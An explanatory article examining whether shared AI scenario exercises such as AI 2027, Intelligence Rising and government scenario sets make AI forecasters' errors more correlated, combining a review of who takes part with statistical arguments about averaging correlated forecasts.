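# Do Shared Scenario Exercises Make AI Forecasters' Errors More Correlated?

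## How a shared scenario could make forecasters wrong together

In an organised scenario exercise, people write, play through or discuss a description of a possible future. Nuclear strategists took up the practice after the Second World War, and businesses followed. In the 2020s, governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and research groups have used it to explore the future of AI. Many participants also make forecasts that attach dates and probabilities to what AI systems will do. They often read the same few scenarios and sometimes play one through together, which could make their forecasts wrong in the same direction at the same time. No known study has directly measured whether this happens, so an answer has to draw on statistical theory, experiments on groups, the experience of other professions and AI forecasts whose dates have passed.

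### Scenarios and forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, trace the scenario to Herman Kahn of RAND, the American research organisation. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so strategists had no record from which to estimate odds. Kahn invented cases for planners to learn from, which he called "ersatz experience". Later practice is more orderly. Planners pick the uncertainties that matter most, combine extreme values of each, and work backwards from each combination to a story of how the world got there. Two uncertainties with two extremes each give four futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts from six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how widely people adopt it and how far countries cooperate, and ends with five written futures. They range from a slowdown to a "take-off" in which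 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office left the likelihood of each future out of scope.

A forecast is a claim that events can contradict. To check whether a question is fit to forecast, Scoblic and Tetlock use an old test of whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI transform work?" is too vague to pass this test, unlike "Will the US unemployment rate exceed 8% in December 2030?"

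Scenario writers describe what could plausibly happen, while forecasters estimate how probable it is, and people confuse the two. Each detail a writer adds makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it more convincing. In Scoblic and Tetlock's example, people may judge a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait to be more likely than a war with China from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. A reader who treats a vivid scenario as likely has in effect accepted a forecast, even if the writer never made one.

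People who forecast AI use scenarios mostly because they do not trust the forecasts enough to plan on them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, argues that neither expertise in AI nor skill in forecasting has produced reliable predictions. Forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, but for many of the largest AI questions there are no similar events. Scenarios at least let a planner check whether a policy would work in several different futures. But most policies would work in some and fail in others, so the planner still has to forecast which futures are more likely.

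Researchers have therefore tried to combine scenarios with forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes breaking each scenario into the forces that drive it, and then into observable signals. Forecasters put probabilities on the signals, and planners revise the scenarios as the outcomes become known. Scoblic and Tetlock had suggested much the same, because even the best forecasters do little better than guess three to five years out, while short-run questions can give early hints of which long-run scenario is unfolding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, advises policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to optimise around.

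*AI 2027*, a narrative from a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, draws on wargames and gives a concrete account of what its writers thought would happen. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for style, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, had slipped to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Anyone who read the title as a median got a date a year earlier than Kokotajlo's actual median, so all the readers who made that mistake erred in the same direction.

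### Agreement, accuracy and correlated error

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it can be positive or negative. Someone who predicts 2031 for an event that happens in 2027 has an error of +4 years. Spread is how far forecasts differ from one another. Researchers usually report it as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the forecasts. Spread can be measured as soon as the forecasts come in, but errors are unknown until the event happens, which can take a long time for the larger AI milestones. This is one reason people often discuss agreement when they would rather discuss accuracy.

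In an invented case, five forecasters predict when an AI milestone will arrive, attend a workshop on a shared scenario, and then predict again. The milestone arrives in 2027.

| Forecaster | Before | After | Error before (years) | Error after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2031 | +2 | +4 |
| B | 2031 | 2032 | +4 | +5 |
| C | 2034 | 2033 | +7 | +6 |
| D | 2038 | 2034 | +11 | +7 |
| E | 2043 | 2035 | +16 | +8 |
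| Mean | 2035 | 2033 | +8 | +6 |

The workshop narrowed the range of the forecasts from 14 years to 4, but it reduced the mean error only from 8 years to 6. All five forecasts were too late both before and after it. E's error halved, while A, who had been nearly right, moved two years toward the group's view and became less accurate. Someone who saw only the narrower range would greatly overestimate how much the five had learned.

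Now suppose that the milestone arrives in 2040 instead. The workshop then moves the mean forecast from 5 years too early to 7 years too early. Before the workshop, the forecasts fell on both sides of 2040 because of E, but afterwards all five are too early. The forecasts and their convergence are unchanged, but the workshop now makes the forecasts less accurate instead of more accurate.

Neither version can show whether error correlation changed. Error correlation is how much two forecasters' errors rise and fall together across many questions, and a single outcome gives only one error per person. Five people who have never met can all predict too late a date for the same surprising event.

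Correlation between forecasters' errors shows up only across several questions, so suppose that A and B each answer four. Before a workshop, A misses by +5, +5, −5 and −5 years, and B by +5, −5, +5 and −5. Their errors are uncorrelated and cancel on two of the four questions, so their mean forecast misses by 2.5 years on average. After the workshop, both miss by +2, −2, +2 and −2. Each forecaster's error has fallen from 5 years to 2, but their errors are now perfectly correlated and never cancel. The error of the mean forecast has therefore fallen only from 2.5 years to 2, a much smaller gain for anyone relying on it. Error correlation can rise while every individual forecast improves, so a rise alone is not evidence of harm.

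A blind spot is a mistaken assumption or an omission that pushes forecasts away from the truth, and it is shared when it pushes many forecasters the same way. If all five people in the table believe that a chip shortage will hold AI back more than it really does, their dates will be late wherever chips matter and roughly right elsewhere, so their errors will be correlated. But if a blind spot made everybody late by the same six years on every question, an ordinary correlation coefficient would not detect it. The coefficient measures only how errors vary around each person's own average, so researchers also need to look at the average error.

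### From common assumptions to common failures

The suspicion about scenario exercises is a causal claim with several parts, and it is easier to judge with the parts laid out:

1. An exercise supplies common assumptions to people who would otherwise have reasoned separately.
2. Their beliefs about the future move together.
3. Their forecast errors align across many questions.
4. Institutions that rely on those beliefs fail together.

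Scenario exercises clearly supply common assumptions. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, in which participants act out roles, always starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. The Government Office for Science wants its five futures to serve as a shared baseline across the British government. When several institutions adopt the same scenario, or the same small set, it becomes a consensus scenario, and any force its writers left out is missing from all of those institutions' planning. Separately published scenarios are not fully independent either. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, asked existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, for informal feedback on its own set.

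The remaining steps are less certain. People can play a role for an afternoon without changing their beliefs. If they do adopt the scenario's assumption, it misleads them only where it is wrong. Institutions fail together only if they act on the forecasts and keep nothing in reserve. In the invented case, suppose that a ministry relies on A, an AI company on C and a funder on E. Before the workshop, the ministry is preparing for 2029, which is two years too late. Afterwards, all three are preparing for some year between 2031 and 2035, so none of them is close to ready in 2027.

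Sarma and colleagues come closest to stating this worry directly. In a passage on how forecasts shape the events they predict, they write that forecasting communities and AI labs "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors". They call for competing models built on different assumptions to test whether the apparent convergence of AI forecasts reflects a genuine signal or shared blind spots. They also describe how incentives might produce such errors. The firms that spend the most on AI often have the boldest timelines, so corporate forecasts and spending reinforce each other.

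The RAND report's remark on correlated errors is a single sentence about networks and incentives, with no measurement to support it. Scenario exercises are one place where such networks meet, but applying the remark to them is an inference. The remark is also in tension with the report's claim that timelines have shortened across expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, and that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. If the people behind those methods read one another's work and respond to similar incentives, their agreement is weaker evidence than the report suggests. The report also finds that the range of estimates has narrowed, but this doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

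### The case for the exercises

There is little reason to believe the worry's assumption that forecasters who stay away from exercises make independent errors. They read the same papers, watch the same benchmark scores and often trained in the same departments, so they may share a blind spot without ever having met. An exercise that includes a chip engineer could remove that blind spot and make their errors less correlated. Forecasters differ for bad reasons as well as good ones. In the invented case, E may have said 2043 because E had not seen evidence that A had. Once private evidence, which only one or a few forecasters have, is shared, E's forecast ought to move, and it would be perverse to keep E ignorant for the sake of a wider spread.

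Good exercises also get people to consider more than the one future most of them assume by default. The Government Office for Science chose its scenarios to stretch policymakers' thinking and expose blind spots. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* ranges from a new AI winter, a long lull in progress, to an intelligence explosion. Someone who takes both extremes seriously may well end up with a less conventional forecast, or with more uncertainty about their original one.

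The British scenarios have no probabilities attached and deliberately leave out any response by the UK government, so they are incomplete as descriptions of what will happen. A department can test its pension policy against mass unemployment without thinking mass unemployment is likely. If the exercise doesn't change what participants expect to happen, it won't make their forecasting errors more correlated.

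People who share a starting point can still reach different conclusions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Participants disagreed about what to do, and those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. Sarma and colleagues observe more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The AI Futures Project reports that its exercises end in quite different ways, and it offers $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

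Shared expectations can be useful even when nobody can confirm that they are correct. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Chip makers adopted it as a common roadmap and coordinated their investment around it, so it became partly self-fulfilling. Sharing a forecast of this kind makes it more accurate.

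Labeling a scenario "not a prediction" limits what the writer is claiming but does little to change how readers respond. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people who have envisioned a scenario tend to think it more likely and to notice evidence that it is coming true. Predd and colleagues' participants disagreed about policy, but this doesn't rule out a shared forecasting error, since people can disagree about how to respond to AGI while all holding the same mistaken date for it. However, the worry about correlated errors requires that exercises make errors more alike than they would otherwise have been, and agreement among participants can't establish that. Testing it would take forecasts on many questions, from people who attended and comparable people who did not, recorded before and after the exercise and then scored against what happened.

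## AI scenario exercises and who takes part

None of the best-known AI scenario exercises has published its participants' forecasts from before and after the event, so the public record doesn't show whether or how the exercises changed them. The organisers have published other details, including who wrote the material, what kinds of people attended and what they all read. These details show how much the exercises have in common.

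### The main exercises

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Four of its five authors and two new colleagues later wrote the group's *AI 2040*, a story that is mainly a recommendation. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and humanity delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040.

Intelligence Rising, an older project, is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, officials and experts face a single crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic,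 while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) covers a robot insurgency.

The CFG and the Government Office for Science each wrote five scenarios for policymakers to use in planning. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had earlier helped run a small workshop where participants wrote their own scenarios.

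AI companies hold private exercises too. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) summarises Curi's October 2026 article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. According to the summary, senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack.

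| Exercise | Who wrote or ran it | Who took part | What everyone received | Futures | Forecasts recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Five authors | Players in about 25 tabletop exercises; over 100 people who gave feedback | One story | One, with two endings | Authors' own |
| *AI 2040* | Six authors | AI company experts, policymakers and security experts, as advisers | One story | One, set against four other plans | Authors' own |
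| Intelligence Rising | Three designers, who also refereed | Usually 8–12 players a game; 20–60 at conferences | The same rules and chart of AI advances | Each game made its own | None reported |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | RAND researchers | 119 officials, analysts and experts in ten exercises | One crisis | One | None reported |
| CFG | CFG staff | 20 outside experts, as advisers | Draft scenarios | Five | None; CFG decided against likelihoods |
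| Government Office for Science | The office, with two other government bodies | Over 70 experts for the first version in 2023; more for the 2026 update | Evidence on the main uncertainties | Five | None; likelihoods out of scope |
| Scenario-writing workshop | Lifland and colleagues | At least 23 people | A five-stage outline to fill in | One per person | Some during discussion; no comparison published |
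| AI companies' rehearsals | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Senior executives | Not reported | A catastrophe and its aftermath | None reported |

*AI 2027* contains forecasts that anyone can score. But no organiser has published a comparison that could show whether even one player's or adviser's forecast errors changed, let alone whether their errors became more correlated.

The scenario-writing workshop came closest to making such a comparison possible. Participants each wrote a scenario running from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed, discussed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. One question was when they would expect superintelligence if a colleague's scenario had come true up to a certain stage. Because everyone committed to a view before hearing the others, the organisers could have compared the first drafts with the revisions to see whether the groups had converged.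 They instead published six of the scenarios and the results of a feedback survey. Nearly all of the 23 respondents called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion.

A student group later ran its own version and added forecasts on seven AI benchmarks, using private questions on Metaculus with answers due at the end of January 2025. These forecasts would have produced errors to compare. In hindsight, the organisers thought three benchmarks would have been enough for the time they had. Measuring error correlation takes many questions, and participants have only an afternoon, which makes it hard to use the exercises as experiments too.

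### Who plays, and who referees

Intelligence Rising has the fullest record of attendance. Only four of the 43 games were for AI companies. University courses, training programmes and student groups accounted for 19, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call them "relatively socially clustered". Many of the players had probably read the same things beforehand, so if their forecasts were similar, it would be hard to tell how much the game had contributed.

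The 43 games are also less independent of one another than they look. Players may attempt any policy they like, and the facilitator decides on the spot what happens as a result. The same three people designed the game together, facilitated all 43 games and regularly swapped lessons. Theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, but some of that agreement may come from the facilitators rather than from 43 groups arriving at it separately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators' reflections are not independent.

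Every group also played a version with no start-ups among the company roles. The designers, working in 2020, gave those roles to large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft and brought in start-ups only as outside shocks. Start-ups then built many of the best AI systems. In a later version, covered in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams can play OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original omission could have given players a shared blind spot, but only if it affected their forecasts after the exercise, and nobody checked whether it did.

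The game's designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, hoping players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had thought. The faster pace also kept world politics recognisable until the end of the game. It encouraged hundreds of people to change their expectations in the same direction. But the designers now think this pace was closer to what actually happened than their own estimates were. If they are right, players who took the pace seriously would have come to hold views that were both more alike and more accurate.

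The facilitators had the impression that the games could greatly change players' beliefs, and that players who arrived confident about the course of AI came to see how uncertain it was. Together, these effects might move a group's central dates closer together while widening each member's range of plausible dates. The evidence is weak, because the facilitators had designed the games themselves and formed their impressions by talking to players during and just after play. They planned a separate study with surveys and interviews.

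### How different the several futures are

An exercise with several futures should be less likely to give everyone the same expectations than one with a single future, but how much less depends on what the futures have in common. *AI 2027* has a second, more hopeful ending that branches from roughly the same premises, so someone who reads both endings gets two outcomes but only one set of dates up to the branch.

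CFG tried much harder to vary its scenarios. It intended the futures in *The future of AI* to be thought-provoking as well as plausible. Its staff reduced 25 initial factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents at least triple the speed of AI research. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and reworked those into the final five.

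Where several of the five scenarios had similar early years, CFG gave them the same opening text until an event set them apart. This makes sense for a planner who cares about 2032. But the first forecasts to resolve are about the next year or two, and a reader of all five scenarios may have seen only two or three distinct views of that period.

CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. It did this because it thought misuse was more useful for policymakers to consider and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought such futures were unlikely. Forecasters who mistook the set for the full range of possibilities would all overestimate the chance of misuse.

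The Government Office for Science used a similar method. In 2023 it defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. It shortlisted 13 of these and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition it rewrote the evidence and the stories but kept the uncertainties broadly the same, splitting one in two. All five scenarios share some assumptions. Even in the two where progress slows, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. That may well be correct, but departments that rely on these five scenarios will all fail to test their plans against a 2030 in which people write most of the code.

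### The same advisers and the same numbers

The list of CFG's advisers suggests how small the field is. It includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Jeff Alstott of RAND, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Tom Davidson is also on it, and his model of how AI could speed up its own development is one of the main sources for the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, on which Kokotajlo commented. Two more advisers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, have run an exercise for a government. Their *AI National Security Scenarios* summarises a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office. Hamish Hobbs, who also contributed to CFG's scenarios, is the lead author of an OECD paper on AI trajectories that the British government's scenarios cite. CFG's researchers also met regularly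 with other scenario writers in a study group that Convergence Analysis had founded.

CFG excluded people with direct industry ties from its expert group to keep commercial interests out. Other organisers include such people. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise in April 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several security companies, who advised it on where to invest in automated cyber defences. An army and its suppliers can learn a lot from each other this way, but they can also end up preparing for the same attack.

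People who share an adviser can still disagree, however. Sarma and colleagues thank Arvind Narayanan as well as Kokotajlo, and Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy far more slowly than Kokotajlo does. Outside advice also made CFG's scenarios more varied in at least one case. Its staff had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that a long, tense standoff was also possible, and CFG wrote both endings.

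Scenario projects borrow each other's numbers more directly than each other's opinions. To estimate how much computing power the largest AI training runs will use, CFG took the projections behind *AI 2027* as its usual upper limit. *AI 2027* projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, and CFG's five scenarios start from rates between 2.5 and 3.5. If 3.4 turned out to be far too low, all five scenarios would probably be too low as well.

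Scenario writers took a second number from forecasters. RE-Bench is a test of AI research skills from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. When CFG was writing, the median forecast on Metaculus for the best score by the end of 2025 was 1.21. CFG used this median as an early milestone in Take-off, the fastest of its five scenarios. Someone who read the scenario and then went to Metaculus to forecast might take the matching figures as confirmation, even though the scenario's figure came from Metaculus.

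The British scenarios do not list *AI 2027* among their references, but they rely on Epoch AI and METR for much the same purposes. This is again partly good, because anyone forecasting AI would do worse by ignoring METR's measurements. METR estimates the length of software task that AI systems can complete on their own about half the time, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But forecasters could all read too much into this figure. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's results come from structured tasks with checkable answers and do not directly measure performance on messier work. Forecasters who all forgot this would make the same mistake about office jobs, even if they had never attended the same exercise or read the same scenario.

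Both CFG and the scenario-writing workshop also used Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a model. Some of this attention is deserved, since the scenario anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT. People who copy a forecaster with a good record will usually become more accurate, but they will also share that forecaster's future mistakes.

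Language models may be another shared source. Three of them, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the drafting of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. The researchers supplied outlines, checked every citation and revised the text dozens of times. They caught invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims. They saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, but remained wary of blind spots the models might share. Omissions are harder to catch than false citations because there is nothing on the page to check. Two institutions with no contact could leave out the same possibility because both asked the same model for a first draft.

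### The reception of *AI 2027*

If any scenario has changed many people's forecasts, it is probably *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, and by then the team had also spoken at Harvard and OpenAI. Some visitors will have mistaken 2027, the authors' most likely year, for their median, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the site to prevent this.

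The difference arises because such a story is built from the most likely event at each step, so it tends to run ahead of its authors' own median. One reader wrote a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team replied that each of these shocks might have, say, a 30% chance of happening. A writer who includes only events that are more likely than not will leave out all three. If the shocks are independent, though, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A future without shocks is still more likely than any other single combination, since the chance of a crash and nothing else is only about 15%, but the odds are roughly two to one that at least one shock causes a delay.

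The authors later changed their dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo had moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. That may overstate the change, because his median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Sarma and colleagues regard the revision as a healthy response to evidence, but it doesn't help anyone who picked up the earlier date in April 2025 and never heard that he had dropped it. The title of *AI 2040* could cause the opposite misunderstanding, because 2040 is when superintelligence arrives if governments follow its recommendations. Its authors think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

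No known study has measured whether other people changed their forecasts after reading *AI 2027*. Website visits are poor evidence of this because a scenario can attract many readers who already agree with it. One commenter on the team's blog, for example, wrote that the scenario matched what he had been thinking for two years. Comparing forecasts from before and after April 2025 wouldn't be enough either. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts for AGI have shortened from about 50 years away to about five, but AI systems improved enormously over the same period, which gave even forecasters who had never heard of *AI 2027* good reason to change their forecasts.

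The published responses show disagreement. The team estimated that progress to superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. That requires nearly every part of AI research to speed up enormously, and Steve Newman argued that a single bottleneck would make the estimate wrong. Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of an advanced data centre. The team replied that the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. These critics were clearly not persuaded, but their responses are a poor guide to how other readers reacted, because people who publish rebuttals are unusually confident in their own views and the team chose which responses to feature.

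The team also invited bets, and Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The team complained that most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Someone who is wrong about that will lose all of those bets. A researcher testing for correlated errors with 30 forecasting questions drawn from *AI 2027* might likewise have closer to three independent questions, and would need questions whose outcomes can differ from one another.

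Forecasters also take views from one another outside scenario exercises. According to Sarma and colleagues, models by Tom Davidson and by Ajeya Cotra, who also commented on the RAND report, are shaping expectations about AI timelines in research, industry and government. Yet independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce such models' results or find errors in their code. If many people take their dates from a few forecasters, one forecaster's mistake can spread widely among people who have never attended an exercise. A survey could ask forecasters whose dates they rely on, but people may misjudge how independent their own views are. Finding out whether deferring to others makes forecasters less accurate would require scored forecasts.

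## What a shared source does to an average forecast

People average forecasts in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the number of forecasters, how accurate each one is and how correlated their errors are. Statisticians worked out the arithmetic decades ago. It shows when a shared scenario would make an average forecast worse and when it would make it better, but not how any real exercise affected its participants.

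### How many forecasters an average is worth

Suppose n forecasters answer many questions. Each forecaster's errors average zero, so no one is consistently early or late. Everyone's errors have the same variance s², which here equals the average squared error. The errors of any two forecasters have correlation r.

The error of the mean forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². The variance of the sum has n terms of s², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each forecaster paired with each other forecaster. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives:

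error variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Suppose n forecasters' errors each have variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. If r is 0, the error variance of their average forecast is s²/n, so averaging a hundred forecasters reduces it to a hundredth of one forecaster's. If r is 1, it is s², and a hundred forecasters are no better than one. For values in between, it falls toward rs² as the group grows, but never below it. At a correlation of 0.3, at least 30% of a single forecaster's error variance remains however many forecasters join.

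Dividing s² by the variance of the mean gives the effective number of forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise. A hundred forecasters are equivalent to about 9 independent ones when r is 0.1 and about 3 when r is 0.3. At 0.3, a thousand forecasters are also equivalent to about 3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

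The decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller set of independent ones. Leslie Kish had already given survey statisticians an equivalent formula. One more correlated expert usually adds very little, a result that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called surprising and explained geometrically in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*. At a correlation of 0.3, adding a tenth forecaster raises the equivalent number of independent forecasters only from 2.65 to 2.70.

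A new forecaster improves an average more when its errors differ from the group's. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes Robin Hogarth's result that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation can be more valuable than adding those with the best individual records. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in AI forecasters on 113 yes/no questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of five models, but it was the hardest to replace in the best team because its forecasts were least like those of the other leading models. Removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because each could largely substitute for the other.

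Repeated answers from a single language model are near the opposite extreme. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Two answers from the same model to the same question had errors with a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers counted as about 1.1 independent ones. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the part of the error they shared barely changed. These figures don't carry over to a workshop, because people are not copies of one another, but they show that a large fall in spread can have little to do with accuracy.

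The variance formula also leaves out bias. If all forecasters share a bias of B towards late dates on every question, the expected squared error of their mean forecast is larger by B², and adding more forecasters with the same bias doesn't reduce that amount. Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups, writes the crowd's expected squared error as the sum of B², a term that shrinks as the crowd grows, and a term that depends on how its members' errors vary together.

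### A scenario as a public signal

Treating the scenario as one more piece of evidence shows where the correlation might come from. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) presents a model of this kind for financial analysts, who all read the same public information about a company and each know something the others do not.

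Each forecaster has a private signal, which equals the true answer plus an independent random error. Everyone also reads the scenario, which equals the true answer plus its own error. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal tends to have a smaller error. Let the scenario's precision be a and each private signal's precision be b, and suppose the forecasters have no other information.

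A sensible forecaster weights each signal by its precision, giving the scenario a weight of a/(a + b) and the private signal a weight of b/(a + b). The forecaster's error is then the same weighted mixture of the two signals' errors. Its variance works out at 1/(a + b), which is lower than the 1/b that the private signal would give alone. But every forecast now contains the same slice of the scenario's error. That slice has a variance of a/(a + b)², and dividing it by the total variance gives the error correlation:

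r = a/(a + b)

The correlation between forecasters' errors rises from zero without the scenario to 0.5 with it, if the scenario is as precise as one forecaster's private signal. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives the same figure for AI forecasters that weight public and private evidence of equal quality equally.

With 20 forecasters and both precisions set to 1, each forecaster has an error variance of 1 before reading the scenario, and their mean has an error variance of 1/20, or 0.05. After they all read the scenario and use its information correctly, each forecaster's variance falls to 0.5, but the variance of the mean rises to 0.2625, more than five times what it was.

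The average got worse because it gives the scenario too much weight. Someone who could see all 21 signals would give each a weight of 1/21, but each forecaster gives the scenario a weight of 1/2, so the average does too. Averaging cancels most of the error from the private signals but none of the scenario's error, which is the same in all 20 forecasts. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast*, proved that averages of analysts' forecasts overweight common information in this way, and proposed a correction that uses the change in the average over time.

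*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) qualifies this explanation, because an average can also go wrong by giving private information too little weight. Suppose public evidence points to 2035 for some milestone. One forecaster privately knows of a reason to move the date two years earlier, and another privately knows of a separate reason to move it three years earlier. Someone who knew both reasons would say 2030. The two forecasters say 2033 and 2032, and their average is 2032.5. This average gives the public evidence its full weight, but gives each private reason only half the weight it should have. Giving the forecasts larger weights would not fix this, because any weight on a forecast applies equally to the public and private information in it.

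The example with equal precisions is also close to the worst case for the average. The table shows results for the same 20 forecasters when the scenario is better or worse.

| Precision of the scenario (private signal = 1) | Error variance of one forecaster | Error correlation | Effective number of forecasters | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 1.00 | 0 | 20 | 0.050 |
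| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.162 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The error correlation rises all the way down the table, but the error of the mean rises and then falls. A very good scenario makes the forecasts nearly identical and makes their average more accurate than it would be without the scenario. Some algebra shows that the scenario makes the average worse whenever a is less than (n − 2)b. With 20 forecasters, the scenario must be more than 18 times as precise as a private signal to improve the average. With two forecasters, it never makes the average worse.

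This is a demanding standard, and few scenarios about the 2030s are likely to meet it. But only someone who averages many forecasts has reason to worry about that. A ministry that takes advice from one forecaster should want that forecaster to read the scenario, because doing so lowers the forecaster's error variance in every row. The standard also assumes that the exercise only involves handing out a scenario. If the 20 forecasters instead told one another everything they privately knew, and combined it correctly with the scenario, they would all give the same forecast, with an error variance of 1/21, or 0.048. Their errors would be perfectly correlated, but their average would be slightly more accurate than when they were independent.

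### Average error minus diversity

Another way to check these results uses an identity that holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the forecasters − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared difference between each forecast and the mean forecast. Aitchison and colleagues credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who worked on neural networks, and Page teaches it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the proof line by line. Each forecaster's error is the error of the mean plus the difference between that forecaster's forecast and the mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over the forecasters makes the cross term disappear, because the differences add up to zero.

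In the model with 20 forecasters, the average squared error before the scenario is 1 and diversity is 0.95. The difference, 0.05, is the squared error of the average forecast. After the scenario, the average squared error is 0.5 and diversity is 0.2375, so the average forecast's squared error rises to 0.2625. It rises because the scenario reduces diversity by about 0.71 but the average squared error by only 0.5.

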